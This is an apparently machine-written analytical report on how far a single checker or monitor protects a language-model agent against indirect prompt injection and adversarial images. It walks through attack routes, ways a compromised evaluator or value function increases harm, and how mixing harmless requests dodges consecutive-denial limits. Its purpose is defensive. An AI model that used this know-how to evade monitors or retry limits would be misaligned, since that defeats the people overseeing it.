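# How far one robust checking component can protect a language-model agent whose other components are compromised

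## Compound agents, compromised components and checkers

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model chooses actions, such as opening a web page, answering an email or placing an order, and other software carries them out for a user. A language model on its own only continues text, so to act it needs other components to turn the outside world into input it can process, turn its output into action, and judge the result. A compound agent is a system of several components, at least one of them a language model, that together take actions for a user.

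Compound agents read web pages and messages from strangers, so an attacker can sometimes take over a component without breaking into the computer it runs on. One response is to add a checker, a component that judges another component's output or proposed action. Evaluators, judges, classifiers and monitors are all checkers. When an attacker already controls the components before the checker, how much safety one sound checker adds depends a good deal on what "sound" means.

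### A shopping agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest red backpack with a rating of at least four stars. The agent has four parts. A captioner turns the product photographs into short descriptions. A policy model, the language model that chooses actions, reads the user's request, the page and the captions, then proposes a step, such as opening a listing, going back or placing an order. A checker allows or stops each proposed order. A tool, ordinary software with access to the shop and the user's payment details, places the orders that the checker allows. The captioner and the policy model are upstream components because their output reaches the checker.

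Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked agents much like this one, with a captioner, a policy model and an evaluator, on a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. They drew each agent as a graph with an arrow wherever one component's output becomes another's input. Their evaluator had more influence than the shopping agent's checker. It judged the whole run after the policy model had finished, and if it rejected the run, it wrote a comment that the policy model read before trying again. The shopping agent's checker can stop an order but cannot propose another. In some systems, the veto belongs to a runtime monitor, trusted code that allows or denies each tool call before it takes effect.

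### Indirect prompt injection and the threat model

Suppose one of the sellers offers a grey rucksack for 90 dollars and falsely writes in its description that the user has changed the request and that this rucksack is the right item. The policy model has to read descriptions to do its work, and it may act on the seller's sentence as if the user had written it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, rather than typing them to the model directly as in ordinary prompt injection.

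Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and listed the routes by which planted text can reach a model. The text may be on a web page that a search brings up, in an email, in a code repository or inside an image, and a short first instruction may tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers hid instructions on a web page where human readers could not see them, and these changed the behaviour of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, as it read the page in the browser's sidebar. *Generative AI Models* (2024) mentions that text can also be hidden in Unicode tags, characters that a model processes but a screen does not display.

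The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's prompts and the seller's description as one stream of text, with no built-in distinction between instruction and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. Because a language model lacks that separation, the NCSC thinks it possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*). It prefers to think of the model as a deputy that an attacker can confuse. The seller cannot spend the user's money herself, but the agent can, so she only needs to persuade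 it to.

This is an argument about the technology, not a measurement. Developers do train models to prioritize a user's instructions over text that merely looks like an instruction, and Wu and colleagues guess that such training explains why GPT-4o resisted their attacks better than the older GPT-4V. Many of the attacks still worked on GPT-4o. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) concludes that designers should assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. A checker is one such safeguard, but a checker that is itself a language model is also vulnerable to injection.

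A checker's performance depends on the attacker it faces, so any result needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in much the same way. The usual threat model for agents gives the attacker control over only some of the content that the agent reads. The seller, for example, can edit her own listing but cannot change other sellers' listings, the layout of the shop, the user's request, the developer's prompts or the models' weights (the numbers set by training).

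Within these limits, Wu and colleagues let their attacker either add one piece of text to a listing or alter one product image, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 256. People do not notice a change of that size, and the image filled less than 5% of the page, but the change can still mislead the agent. If the captioner's weights are public, the seller can compute which small changes make a false caption most likely, and the policy model then reads that caption as a description of the picture.

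The attacker's knowledge matters as much as what she can edit. A seller who doesn't know about the checker will target only the policy model with her text. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and designs her attack against them, will also target the checker if her text can reach it.

### Unattacked, robust and compromised checkers

A component is compromised when its output serves the attacker's goal. The altered photograph compromises the captioner, and also the policy model if it follows the false caption. The checker can then be in one of three situations.

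The checker may be unattacked, meaning that it receives no attacker-controlled input. For example, it may read only the user's request and the shop's own record of the item. It may be robust, meaning that it reads the seller's description but keeps its error rate low even when she knows about the checker and words the description to mislead it. Or it may be compromised like the components before it, and approve the grey rucksack because of a line the seller put in the listing for that purpose.

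No useful checker is entirely free of the attacker's influence, since it has to read an order proposed by a hijacked policy model. "Unattacked" is best read as meaning that the checker receives nothing from the attacker except the action it has to judge. Even that can be hard to arrange, because a policy model that explains its orders in free text can pass the seller's sentences to the checker.

In experiments, researchers often supply the unattacked condition themselves. Wu and colleagues simulated it by giving the evaluator a clean caption while the policy model received the false one. This is a reasonable way to isolate the evaluator's contribution, but a deployed agent would need to obtain the clean caption somehow, and its only captioner is under attack. Compared with having no evaluator, the agent was safer when the evaluator received the clean caption and less safe when it received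 the false one. Wu and colleagues warn that the improvement seen with the clean caption can create a "false sense of security".

The unattacked result could not have predicted the other because a checker's error rate depends on its inputs, and an attacker who can send text to the checker changes those inputs. Suppose two checkers each stop 90 of 100 hijacked orders when they read only the request and the order. One is a few lines of code that compare the price with a limit, and the other is a language model. If both also receive the seller's description, the code ignores it and performs as before. The language model might also perform as before, or it might approve every order whose description claims that the user has already confirmed the purchase. The first test can't show that only the language model could fail this way, because both checkers scored the same on it.

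A test in which nobody attacks the checker shows roughly the most protection the checker can give. An attacker who gains access to the checker can always choose not to use that access, so, other things equal, the best attack on a reachable checker lets through at least as much as the best attack on an unreachable one. Such a test is useful to a designer who has a way of keeping the attacker's content away from the checker. Evidence that a checker is robust has to come from people who tried hard to break it, or from a proof about how it works.

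### Error rates

Suppose the shopping agent meets the dishonest listing in 100 runs. In 40 of them the policy model proposes to order the grey rucksack, and in the other 60 it carries on with the user's request. The checker stops 30 of the 40 harmful orders and lets 10 through.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves her goal. Without the checker it would have been 40%, and with the checker it is 10%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the checker lets through, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. If a stopped order ends the run, the two rates are linked by a simple product:

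attack success rate = share of runs with a harmful proposal × miss rate = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

If the agent can try again after a veto, as Wu and colleagues' agents could, later attempts add to the total, so the product understates it.

A checker that stopped every order would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless, so a test also needs runs without an attack. These runs measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate actions that the checker stops. If the agent proposes 200 legitimate orders and the checker stops 6, the false alarm rate is 3%. Wu and colleagues report a related figure, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

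These numbers don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues started each attacked run on the page that held the planted text or image, because an attack that the agent never meets cannot be scored. In a real shop, most purchases would involve no manipulated listing. If one in a thousand did, then in 100,000 purchases the agent would meet 100 attacks, the policy model would propose 40 harmful orders, and the checker would stop 30 of them. The checker would also stop about 3,000 legitimate orders, so a false alarm rate that looks small in a test can still make a checker too annoying to keep.

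### Defence in depth

Engineers layered safeguards long before language models existed. This approach is called defence in depth, and it means that harm occurs only if every layer fails. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the trench systems of the First World War and its use in nuclear safety to the Hanford plutonium works, apparently in 1958. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels for a power plant, from careful design to off-site emergency response, each acting when the one before it fails. It treats the levels' independence as key, and notes that a fire, flood or earthquake can damage several at once. The best-known picture of the idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares each layer to a slice of cheese whose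 holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason was writing about accidents in hospitals and other hazardous workplaces. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". In this respect it fits an attacker badly, because the seller does not wait for the holes to line up. Reason calls the long-lasting holes latent conditions, which are weaknesses that result from decisions by designers and managers. He points out that people can find and repair them before anything goes wrong, but an attacker can look for them too.

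In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the model to AI safety. The hope is that the error rates of independent layers multiply, so that two checks that each miss one harmful action in ten would together miss only one in a hundred.

### What the protection depends on

A single checker protects the user only if every harmful action must go through it, it recognises each one as harmful, and the attacker cannot compromise it.

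The shopping agent's checker sees only orders, so other harmful actions could easily bypass it. The seller may not even want an order. Some of the attacks that Wu and colleagues built aim to make the agent report a false price, colour or number of reviews, and that answer goes straight to the user. If the policy model can also edit the user's saved delivery address, it can redirect a parcel by changing the address before it sends a proper order to the checker.

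Recognizing a bad order is hard even when the order accurately describes the purchase. Suppose the seller does offer a red backpack with good ratings, but at twice the price of the cheapest one. The order matches the request in everything except "cheapest". A checker that reads only the request and the order cannot tell that a cheaper backpack was on the page, so it also needs to know what else was for sale.

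Most of that information is in listings, which sellers write. Showing the checker more of the page helps it recognise a bad order, but also gives the seller more places to put text that could compromise the checker.

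## How an attack passes from one component to the next

The seller can edit only her own listing, but its content can affect components that never read it. The captioner or the policy model processes the listing and passes its output to other components, and the agent may eventually place an order. Wu and colleagues trace this route by measuring how much damage each intermediate output could still cause. How much damage a checker prevents or adds depends on whether it can only veto a proposal, can send the agent back for another attempt, or can choose among several proposals.

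### The agent graph

In an agent graph, the components are nodes and the arrows between them are edges. Two more nodes represent the environment (everything the agent observes) and the end of the run. In the shopping agent, the captioner and the policy model each have a direct edge from the environment. If the checker reads listings, it has one too, and the seller can reach it without going through the policy model.

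For an agent that can try again, Wu and colleagues draw the policy model twice, once for each attempt, instead of using a loop. An edge from the evaluator to the second copy carries the evaluator's written comment on the failed attempt. They call this design the reflexion agent.

Some independent evidence suggests that the route matters. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted agents' inputs with noise rather than deliberate attacks, and found that where the corruption entered mattered more than its type. The agents often passed along altered information without recognising the problem.

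### Adversarial influence and edge weights

Suppose the captioner describes a grey rucksack as "a red backpack, the cheapest on the page". One policy model might ignore this caption, while another might order the rucksack at once. Because the effect of an output depends on the components that follow, Wu and colleagues define its adversarial influence as the highest attack success rate it could lead to across all possible later components, assuming the attacker has tampered with none of them.

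A caption or an evaluator's written comment therefore has an influence of 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. An action has an influence of 1 if it leads to the attacker's goal, and page content does if it comes from the part of the page that the attacker can edit. Influence is always 0 or 1 here because Wu and colleagues assume that the site always responds to the same action in the same way. On a less predictable site, it could be between 0 and 1.

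The weight of an edge is the average influence of the outputs that pass along it:

edge weight = average, over runs, of the adversarial influence of the output on that edge

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the caption contains an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal in 80% of runs, and the policy model follows such instructions half the time. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that always followed these instructions would pursue the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The edge leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.4, because only 40% of the policy model's actions lead to the attacker's goal. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is the policy model's own contribution to safety.

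Their measurements on a real agent show a larger fall. When they attacked the captioner of an agent built on GPT-4o, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text, but only 31% of the runs achieved the attacker's goal. The policy model resisted about two thirds of these captions, though it should not have relied on any of them.

An edge's weight depends only on the components before it, so a designer can measure it once and reuse it. Replacing the policy model in the small example would change the 0.4 but not the 0.8. Wu and colleagues reused an earlier measurement to assess a defence in which the language model captions every image itself and overrides any supplied caption that disagrees. The defence cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero. In an earlier experiment, however, they had altered images to mislead a set of public image models, and 38% of the captions that the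 language model then wrote for itself were adversarial. They could therefore set an upper limit of 38% on that attack's success against the new defence without running it again. The limit didn't establish how often the attack would succeed, but it showed that the near-zero result might not last.

Some edges are not used in some runs. If the evaluator accepts the first attempt, the agent makes no second attempt, and Wu and colleagues count the second attempt's influence as 0. If the evaluator accepts 40% of first attempts, the edge from the environment to the second copy of the policy model can have a weight of at most 0.6, even if the attacker controls what that copy would see.

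The weights come from particular attacks, which Wu and colleagues describe as only a lower bound on the risk, so a better attacker could raise all of them. The weight of 0.4 limits the damage that can flow through that one edge, but not what the attacker achieves by another route, such as getting her own text to the checker. The weights are also averages, so they don't show which runs are affected. If two edges into a component each have a weight of 0.3, the attacker may reach the same 30% of runs through both edges, or different runs through each, for a total of as many as 60%. A false answer about a product's colour also counts as much as a fraudulent purchase, provided each was the attacker's goal.

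### A checker that can only veto

The weights describe an agent that somebody has already tested. Simple algebra is more useful to a designer who is still deciding what powers to give a checker. The formulas from here on are this report's own, not results from Wu and colleagues, and the numbers are invented unless a source is cited.

Let *a* be the share of attacked runs with a harmful proposal and *m* the checker's miss rate. If a veto ends the run, the attack success rate is *a* × *m*, as in the shopping agent example. Since *m* cannot exceed 1, the attack success rate cannot exceed *a*. At worst, a checker that the seller has completely compromised approves every harmful order, which leaves the user in the same position as having no checker.

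An adaptive attacker will look for text that makes the product of two probabilities large: that the policy model proposes a harmful action, and that the checker accepts it. This may not be the text that works best on the policy model alone. Suppose one version of the listing produces a harmful proposal in half of all runs, but the checker catches 90% of those proposals, so the attack succeeds in 5% of runs. A subtler version produces a harmful proposal in only 20% of runs, but the checker accepts half of them, so the attack succeeds in 10% of runs and the seller should use this version. The checker still helps, because without it she would have used the first version and succeeded in half of all runs.

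This guarantee assumes, among other things, that *a* stays the same when the designer adds the checker. That assumption may fail if people relax other precautions because of the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of the user. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for users who had switched all approvals off, but arguably a regression for users who had been reviewing each action carefully. Any loss of safety for the careful users would come from giving up their own review, not from the veto.

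The checker must also act before the harm occurs. The reflexion agent's evaluator comes from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In most of that paper's experiments, the evaluator received the user's instruction, the list of actions taken and a screenshot of the final page, so it judged the run after the agent had already acted. This does not matter much on a test site, but in a real shop the order would already have gone through, and rejecting the run would not cancel the order.

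Finally, the formula assumes that the attacker wants to cause an action rather than prevent one. The seller might instead want to stop the user from buying a competitor's backpack. The goals that Wu and colleagues gave their attackers include getting the agent not to select an item, or to report that it is no longer available. With a goal like this, the seller benefits whenever the checker rejects a legitimate order. If the policy model would propose the right purchase in 90% of runs, she succeeds in 10% without a checker, but in 55% if she can make a checker reject half of those legitimate orders.

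A checker's veto limits what an attacker can make the agent do, but it also gives the attacker another way to stop the agent from doing anything. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found short strings that made one safety classifier block over 97% of legitimate requests, although the attacker had to insert the string into the user's own prompts. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a related attack, which plants text that makes a checker reason for a very long time. If the system runs out of time, it must either let the action through or block the user.

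### Rejection followed by another attempt

Many systems return the reason for a rejection and let the agent try again rather than ending the run, because some rejections are mistakes and some bad proposals have a good alternative. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the blocked action does not take effect, and the agent proposes a revised one from the same state. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent either refuse the task or revise its action, and the checker examines the revision too.

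Giving agents feedback when a call is blocked seems to make them more useful, though unevenly. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that stopping the run on detection improved safety but reduced task completion, while returning feedback improved both. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared a bare denial with one that gave feedback. Without feedback, agents often repeated the blocked call. With feedback, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719, and agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%, for example by first obtaining a confirmation. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

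For safety, the retry adds a term to the formula. Let *r* be the share of all attacked runs in which the agent makes a second attempt, and *s* the chance that this attempt ends in the attacker's goal:

attack success = *a* × *m* + *r* × *s*

The checker reduces the agent's risk by *a* × (1 − *m*) by rejecting harmful proposals. If *r* × *s* is larger, the agent is less safe than it would be with no checker.

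False alarms are what make this possible. Let *f* be the chance that the checker rejects a harmless first attempt. The retried runs are then the harmful attempts it caught plus the harmless ones it stopped by mistake:

*r* = *a* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*

If *f* is zero, every retried run was already heading for the attacker's goal, so even if the second attempt always fails the user, the risk only returns to its original level. With false alarms, the checker also sends back runs that were going well, and some of these may now go wrong. The checker therefore does net harm when *s* is greater than the share of its rejections that were correct.

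The table below applies this to an agent that proposes the harmful order in 40% of attacked runs. In the right-hand column, the seller's text also reaches the checker, so the checker misses more harmful orders, rejects more legitimate ones and writes comments that push the agent towards the rucksack on its second attempt.

| | Unattacked checker | Attacked checker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful first attempts accepted (*m*) | 25% | 60% |
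| Harmless first attempts rejected (*f*) | 5% | 50% |
| Runs retried (*r*) | 33% | 46% |
| Rejections that were correct | 91% | 35% |
| Retries that end in the attack (*s*) | 20% | 40% |
| Attack success if rejection ends the run | 10% | 24% |
| Attack success with a retry | 17% | 42% |

The attacked checker would still be worth having as a plain veto, since it reduces the attack's success rate from 40% to 24%. If the agent can retry after a veto, the checker instead raises the rate to 42%. The opposite results that Wu and colleagues obtained with clean and false captions fit this pattern. The checker's written comment is especially suspect because it lets a component meant to stop actions suggest them. A fixed message such as "price above limit" would give the attacker much less opportunity to do this.

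If the policy model stays hijacked, each further attempt raises the chance that the attack succeeds. When the model proposes a harmful order every time and the checker's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*, where *m* is the share of harmful orders the checker misses. With a checker that misses a quarter of them, the attack has a 25% chance of succeeding within one attempt, 58% within three and 94% within ten. Checkers may do better than this in practice, because one that blocks a trick once will probably block it again. But an agent that is given the reason its last attempt failed is unlikely to repeat it word for word, so the checker may miss the new version.

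Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem without an attacker. They had language models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then ran more thorough tests on the programs that had passed. Extra attempts found more programs that passed, but could not reduce the chance that a passing program was wrong. Weaker models produced more of these false successes. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and could be zero for a weak model and a large penalty. The same reasoning applies to agents, where a wrongly accepted action can do much more harm than finishing one more task does good.

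Deployed coding agents limit retries. When Anthropic's system blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this design, previously optional, had become the default on several of its plans. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for the Codex agent, with a limit of three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

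The limit on consecutive denials is the tighter one, but a single approved action resets OpenAI's count. A hijacked agent could therefore avoid that limit by mixing harmless requests with harmful ones, and face only the looser limit. If the checker misses 25% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 58% in three attempts and 94% in ten. The instruction not to work around the block adds little protection, because it depends on the hijacked agent obeying it.

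### Choosing among several candidates

A checker can also compare proposals. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each proposal on its own, from ranking, which picks the best of several. A ranking checker can select a proposal without finding any of them acceptable. Unlike a single vote in a majority vote, its choice alone decides the outcome.

Wu and colleagues attacked the tree search agent from *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), which explores several paths through a website before committing to one. At each step the policy model produces 20 outputs, and the search keeps the most common actions. It tries these actions on the site, and a value function scores the pages they lead to. The value function is a language model that judges whether the task has succeeded, failed, or is on the way to success. The search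 averages 20 such judgements into a score between 0 and 1 for each page, and finally returns to the best page it found.

Suppose the policy model proposes *k* candidates, each harmful with chance *q* independently of the others. A perfect selector avoids harm unless every candidate is harmful. A fully compromised one picks a harmful candidate whenever there is one. The attack success rate therefore lies between these limits:

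perfect selector: *q*^*k*

fully compromised selector: 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

The captioner attack on Wu and colleagues' simplest GPT-4o agent succeeded in 31% of tasks, and their search agent chose among three candidates. With *q* = 0.31 and *k* = 3, the limits are 3% and 67%. A selector whose choices were unrelated to harm would leave the rate at 31%. Adding candidates widens the range, and with five the limits are 0.3% and 84%.

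The main difference from a veto is that a compromised selector can pick an action that the policy model considered but would normally have passed over, while a compromised veto can only approve what the policy model was going to do anyway. Wu and colleagues similarly observe that the more their search agent explores, the more an attacker can exploit it. Unlike a veto, even a perfect selector must choose something, so it picks a harmful action if all three candidates are harmful. Letting it answer "none of these" would remove that remaining 3%.

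Real candidates are not independent, and the results Wu and colleagues measured lay much closer to 31% than these limits do. The candidates all come from the same model reading the same page with the same planted text, so if the text fools the model once, it will probably fool it again. At the extreme, the model might propose only harmful actions on 31% of pages and only harmless ones on the rest. The selector would then never have both kinds to choose from, and the attack would succeed in 31% of runs whether the selector was perfect or compromised.

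Less extreme variation also narrows the range. Suppose each candidate is harmful with chance 0.60 on half of the pages and 0.02 on the other half. The average is still 0.31, but the limits are now 11% and 50%. Such variation is common in language models. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of many mathematics problems and found that the share of correct answers differed greatly between problems. Wu and colleagues set their models to give the most likely output every time, so the 31% is a poor estimate of the chance for a single sample and is better read as the share of tasks on which the attack worked.

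Removing duplicates can make a rare harmful action a regular candidate. Suppose that on every page, ten of the policy model's 20 outputs propose one harmless action, seven propose another, and three propose ordering the rucksack. Each output then has only a 15% chance of being harmful, and the formula gives a compromised selector a 39% chance of choosing the rucksack. But the three most frequent distinct actions always include the rucksack, so a compromised selector could choose it every time. A perfect selector would never choose it. Removing duplicates helps the agent find clever, unusual solutions, but it also keeps harmful actions among the candidates even when an attack rarely works on the policy model.

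The search agent is also limited as a safeguard because it learns how good an action is by trying it, so the value function scores an order only after the agent has placed it. Koh and colleagues could reset their test sites, but they acknowledge that an order in a real shop is hard to undo. They suggest adding a classifier that recognises actions that are hard to undo and prevents the search from trying them, which would add a veto before the selector.

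## What one checker saved in experiments

Wu and colleagues ran the same attack on agents with and without a checker, and varied whether the attacker's content reached the checker. Their agents used models from 2024, so the rates they measured are out of date, but the comparisons still show why a checker helps and how it can make things worse. Developers have since published similar comparisons for agents that are much harder to hijack, but the attackers in those tests do not seem to have tuned their attacks against the added safeguards.

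### The agents and the attacks

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents. Each task pairs an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal. After the agent finished, a program inspected its answer and the state of the site to determine whether the attack had worked.

How often an attack worked depended on what the attacker could alter. Against an agent built on GPT-4o, an instruction planted in the page's text succeeded in 40% of tasks, even though every user request required the agent to look at the screenshot. An attacker who could change only a product image succeeded in 31% of tasks if the agent used a captioner with public weights. The same attack succeeded in 67% of tasks when the policy model was the older GPT-4V. If the agent had no public captioner, the attacker had to alter the image to mislead several public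 image models and hope that it would mislead GPT-4o too. This worked in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions, and in 10% when it saw only the screenshot.

All the experiments with checkers used GPT-4o and the attack on the public captioner, so 31% is the rate a checker had to improve on. The attacker's false caption reached the checker, but she did not otherwise adapt her attack to it. A caption worded to fool the checker might have done more damage.

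| Components that received the false caption | Evaluator with one retry | Tree search with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model (agent has no checker) | 31% | 31% |
| Policy model only | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and checker | 36% | 38% |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

The unattacked evaluator lowered the attack success rate by 6 percentage points, or 19% of its original value. The attacked evaluator raised it by 5 points, or 16%. The unattacked value function lowered the rate by 16% in relative terms, and the attacked one raised it by 23%. Wu and colleagues give the two increases as 15% and 20% in their abstract, close to the 16% and 23% that the absolute rates imply.

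### Where the evaluator's harm came from

In 31% of runs, the policy model's first attempt achieved the attacker's goal. The unattacked evaluator accepted 18 of these 31 points and rejected 13. The second attempts then gave back 7 points:

18 + 7 = 25

When the false caption also reached the evaluator, it accepted 21 points and rejected 10, and the second attempts added 15:

21 + 15 = 36

Even with a clean caption, the evaluator missed 58% of the harmful attempts (18 out of 31), so keeping the attacker's content away from a checker does not make the checker accurate. The false caption raised the miss rate modestly, to 68%. Of the 11-point difference between the unattacked and attacked results, only 3 points came from harmful attempts that the evaluator newly accepted, and the other 8 came from what happened after a rejection.

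If each rejection had ended the run, the same judgements would have given attack success rates of 18% and 21%, both well below 31%. The attacked evaluator still caught a third of the harmful attempts, and the agent became less safe only because it could try again after a rejection.

This reading depends partly on what happened to the site after a rejection. Wu and colleagues scored each run by its final state, and they do not say whether they reset the site between attempts. If they did not, an item the first attempt put in the cart would still be there after a harmless second attempt, and the run would count as a success for the attacker. Such leftover items could explain all 7 points in the unattacked case. In the attacked case they could explain at most 10 of the 15 points, because the evaluator rejected only 10 points' worth of harmful first attempts. The other 5 must come from runs in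 which the first attempt was harmless and the second was harmful. Those 5 points equal the rise from 31% to 36%, so the retry caused the net harm with or without a reset.

The 18% and 21% figures are rough estimates for a checker that can only veto, because the evaluator judged complete runs and such a checker would have less evidence when deciding. A veto would also help the attacker in the tasks where her goal was to prevent an action.

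Adversarial comments from the evaluator account for only part of the damage. When the false caption reached both components, 6% of runs produced a comment that would have led to the attacker's goal if the policy model had followed it. At least 9 of the 15 points therefore came from runs in which the comment was not adversarial. In those runs, the policy model read the false caption again, and even an innocent comment may have led it to act differently than before. Replacing the comment with a fixed message would stop adversarial comments but might not prevent most of the damage.

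An evaluator can also make an agent vulnerable to an attack it would otherwise have resisted. When the policy model received the clean caption and only the evaluator received the false one, 9% of runs produced an adversarial comment and the attack succeeded in 8% of runs. A designer could create this situation by giving a caption-reading evaluator to an agent that works from screenshots alone.

### The value function in tree search

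The value function's results resemble the evaluator's, although the search agent has no retry. With a clean caption, the value function favoured actions that served the user, and the attack success rate fell to 26%. This is a modest gain for a component that chooses the action at every step, perhaps because all three candidate actions were sometimes harmful.

With the false caption, the value function tended to give the attacker's preferred action a high score, and the attack's success rate rose to 38%. More surprisingly, the attack still succeeded in 8% of tasks when the policy model had received no false information, because the search occasionally included a harmful action that the policy model would not otherwise have chosen.

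Splitting the evaluator's figures into what it accepted and what the retry added gives an estimate for a plain veto. The search agent's figures give no such estimate because the value function never simply blocks an action.

### How much could be chance

Wu and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 tasks they used for the runs with checkers. If they used all of them, 31% corresponds to 62 tasks, 25% to 50 and 36% to 72. The sampling error for the agent without a checker is then

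standard error = √(0.31 × 0.69 / 200) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 25% to 37%, which includes the results for both the unattacked and the attacked evaluator. Treated as separate samples, neither the evaluator's benefit nor its harm clearly stands out from chance. The gap between the two evaluator conditions is firmer, at 11 points with a margin of about 9. For the value function it is 12 points, again with a margin of about 9.

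Treating them as separate samples is probably too pessimistic, since the agents presumably faced the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison depends on how many outcomes changed in each direction. If the first attempts were identical in every condition, the unattacked evaluator rejected 26 harmful first attempts, and 14 tasks ended badly after a second attempt. If those 14 were all among the 26, the evaluator improved 12 outcomes and worsened none, which would be very unlikely by chance. If all 14 had gone well at first, it improved 26 and worsened 14, which is much weaker evidence that it helped.

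For the attacked evaluator, the possibilities range from 10 tasks spoiled and none rescued to 30 spoiled and 20 rescued. Chance could easily produce a 30-to-20 split. The direction of the results seems more trustworthy than their size, particularly since the results for the evaluator and the value function shifted the same way in both conditions.

### Prompts, paraphrases and a consistency check

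Wu and colleagues also tested some simpler defences against the captioner attack. Prompting the policy model to trust images over captions and ignore planted instructions did not help, nor did a stricter prompt to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction or a planted instruction. When GPT-4o paraphrased the untrusted text before the policy model read it, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 27.5%, a difference of 7 tasks if there were 200.

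The image consistency check, in which GPT-4o's own captions override the supplied ones, worked far better and brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero. But it requires many model calls, one for every image, and 70% of the pages had more than ten.

Wu and colleagues could only establish that the attack that misleads public image models succeeded at most 38% of the time. The actual rate might be closer to 19%, because the same attack had that success rate against the agent that wrote its own captions, and the two agents work in nearly the same way. Neither figure comes from an attack on the check itself, and a better image attack could exceed both.

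Some evidence suggests that a second, honest description of an image helps protect the agent. In a synthetic test, Wu and colleagues placed an altered image among ordinary ones and asked the model to pick the image that matched the attacker's caption. With small images on a large screen, the attack worked 29% of the time without text describing the original images and 13% of the time with it. With the largest images relative to the screen, the rates were 55% and 38%. In a real shop, though, the same seller usually supplies both the picture and the text beside it.

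### Safeguards on newer agents

More recent comparisons come mostly from system cards, documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, reports tests of agents that write code, operate a computer or use a browser, each with and without added safeguards.

For coding and computer use, the safeguard was a set of prompt injection probes. These inspect what a tool returns, such as a file or web page, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The attacks came from Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human ideas to improve its attacks, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

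The browser tests used attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, with ten attempts at each scenario. Here the safeguard was auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block the model's tool calls. The table gives results for models that reasoned at length before acting. Opus 4.8 is Opus 5's predecessor, and Mythos 5 is another recent Anthropic model.

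| Setting and safeguard | Model | Successful attempts, safeguard off | Successful attempts, safeguard on | Scenarios broken at least once, off | Scenarios broken at least once, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
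| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

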